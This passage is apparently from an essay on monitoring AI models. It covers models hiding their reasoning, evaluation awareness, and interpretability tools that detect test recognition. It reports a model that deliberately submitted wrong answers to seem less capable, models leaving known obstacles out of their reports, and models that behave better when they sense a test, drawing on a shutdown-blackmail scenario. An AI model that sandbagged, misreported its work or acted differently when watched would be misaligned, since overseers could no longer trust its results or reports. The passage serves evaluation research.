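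Models can also leave out their reasoning without being told to hide it. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and cites this loss of visible reasoning as one reason to develop monitors that read activations. So someone who found one model's written reasoning informative has no good grounds for assuming the same of its successor. In Lee and See's terms, trust in written reasoning needs high temporal specificity.

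The reasoning that models do write can still reveal things that their answers don't. The Decoder describes a model that listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of those to wrong ones. Anyone who saw only the submission would have thought the model less capable than it was. Users of an agent are often in that position, because they read its final report and not the many pages of reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of these reports.

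### When a model recognises a test

If written reasoning is unreliable and users can't see activations, they might rely on test results instead, as Shen recommends. Those results can be distorted by test awareness, or evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves outside tests.

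A run of 1,000 scenarios without a harmful act would normally put the true rate of harmful acts below about 0.3 per cent. But if the model recognised 900 of the scenarios as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in use. Those 100 put the rate below only about 3 per cent. If the model recognised all 1,000, the results would provide no evidence about its behaviour outside tests, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

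Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers trained two models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have distorted these results. According to The Decoder, the safety training made the models more likely to write that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more frequent, and when they added them, covert actions became rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

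Written remarks also don't always show whether a model has recognized a test. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a scenario in which it learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model declined to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that this might be a test. But the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across 16 evaluations, the tool found signs of test recognition more than 5 per cent of the time in ten, while in most the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

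Reading a model's internals can therefore show developers that a test result deserves less weight than it seems to. This is probably the clearest case in which developers can learn something by looking inside a language model that they could not learn from its outputs or from more tests of the same kind. Reading the internals doesn't by itself show what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test.

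To find that out, developers have to change something in the model. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Researchers there found internal representations connected with recognising tests, suppressed them and reran the tests. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of them. These results are a better guide to how the model will behave in use, although suppressing a representation may also disturb other parts of the computation.

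Developers can check these tools only on cases where they already know the model recognised a test, and those cases may be the easiest to detect. If they train a model until the signal disappears, the model might have stopped recognising tests, or it might represent the recognition in a form the tool can't read. A developer who finds the signal in ten of 16 evaluations knows to distrust those ten, but still has to watch the model in real use or build tests that look more like real use.
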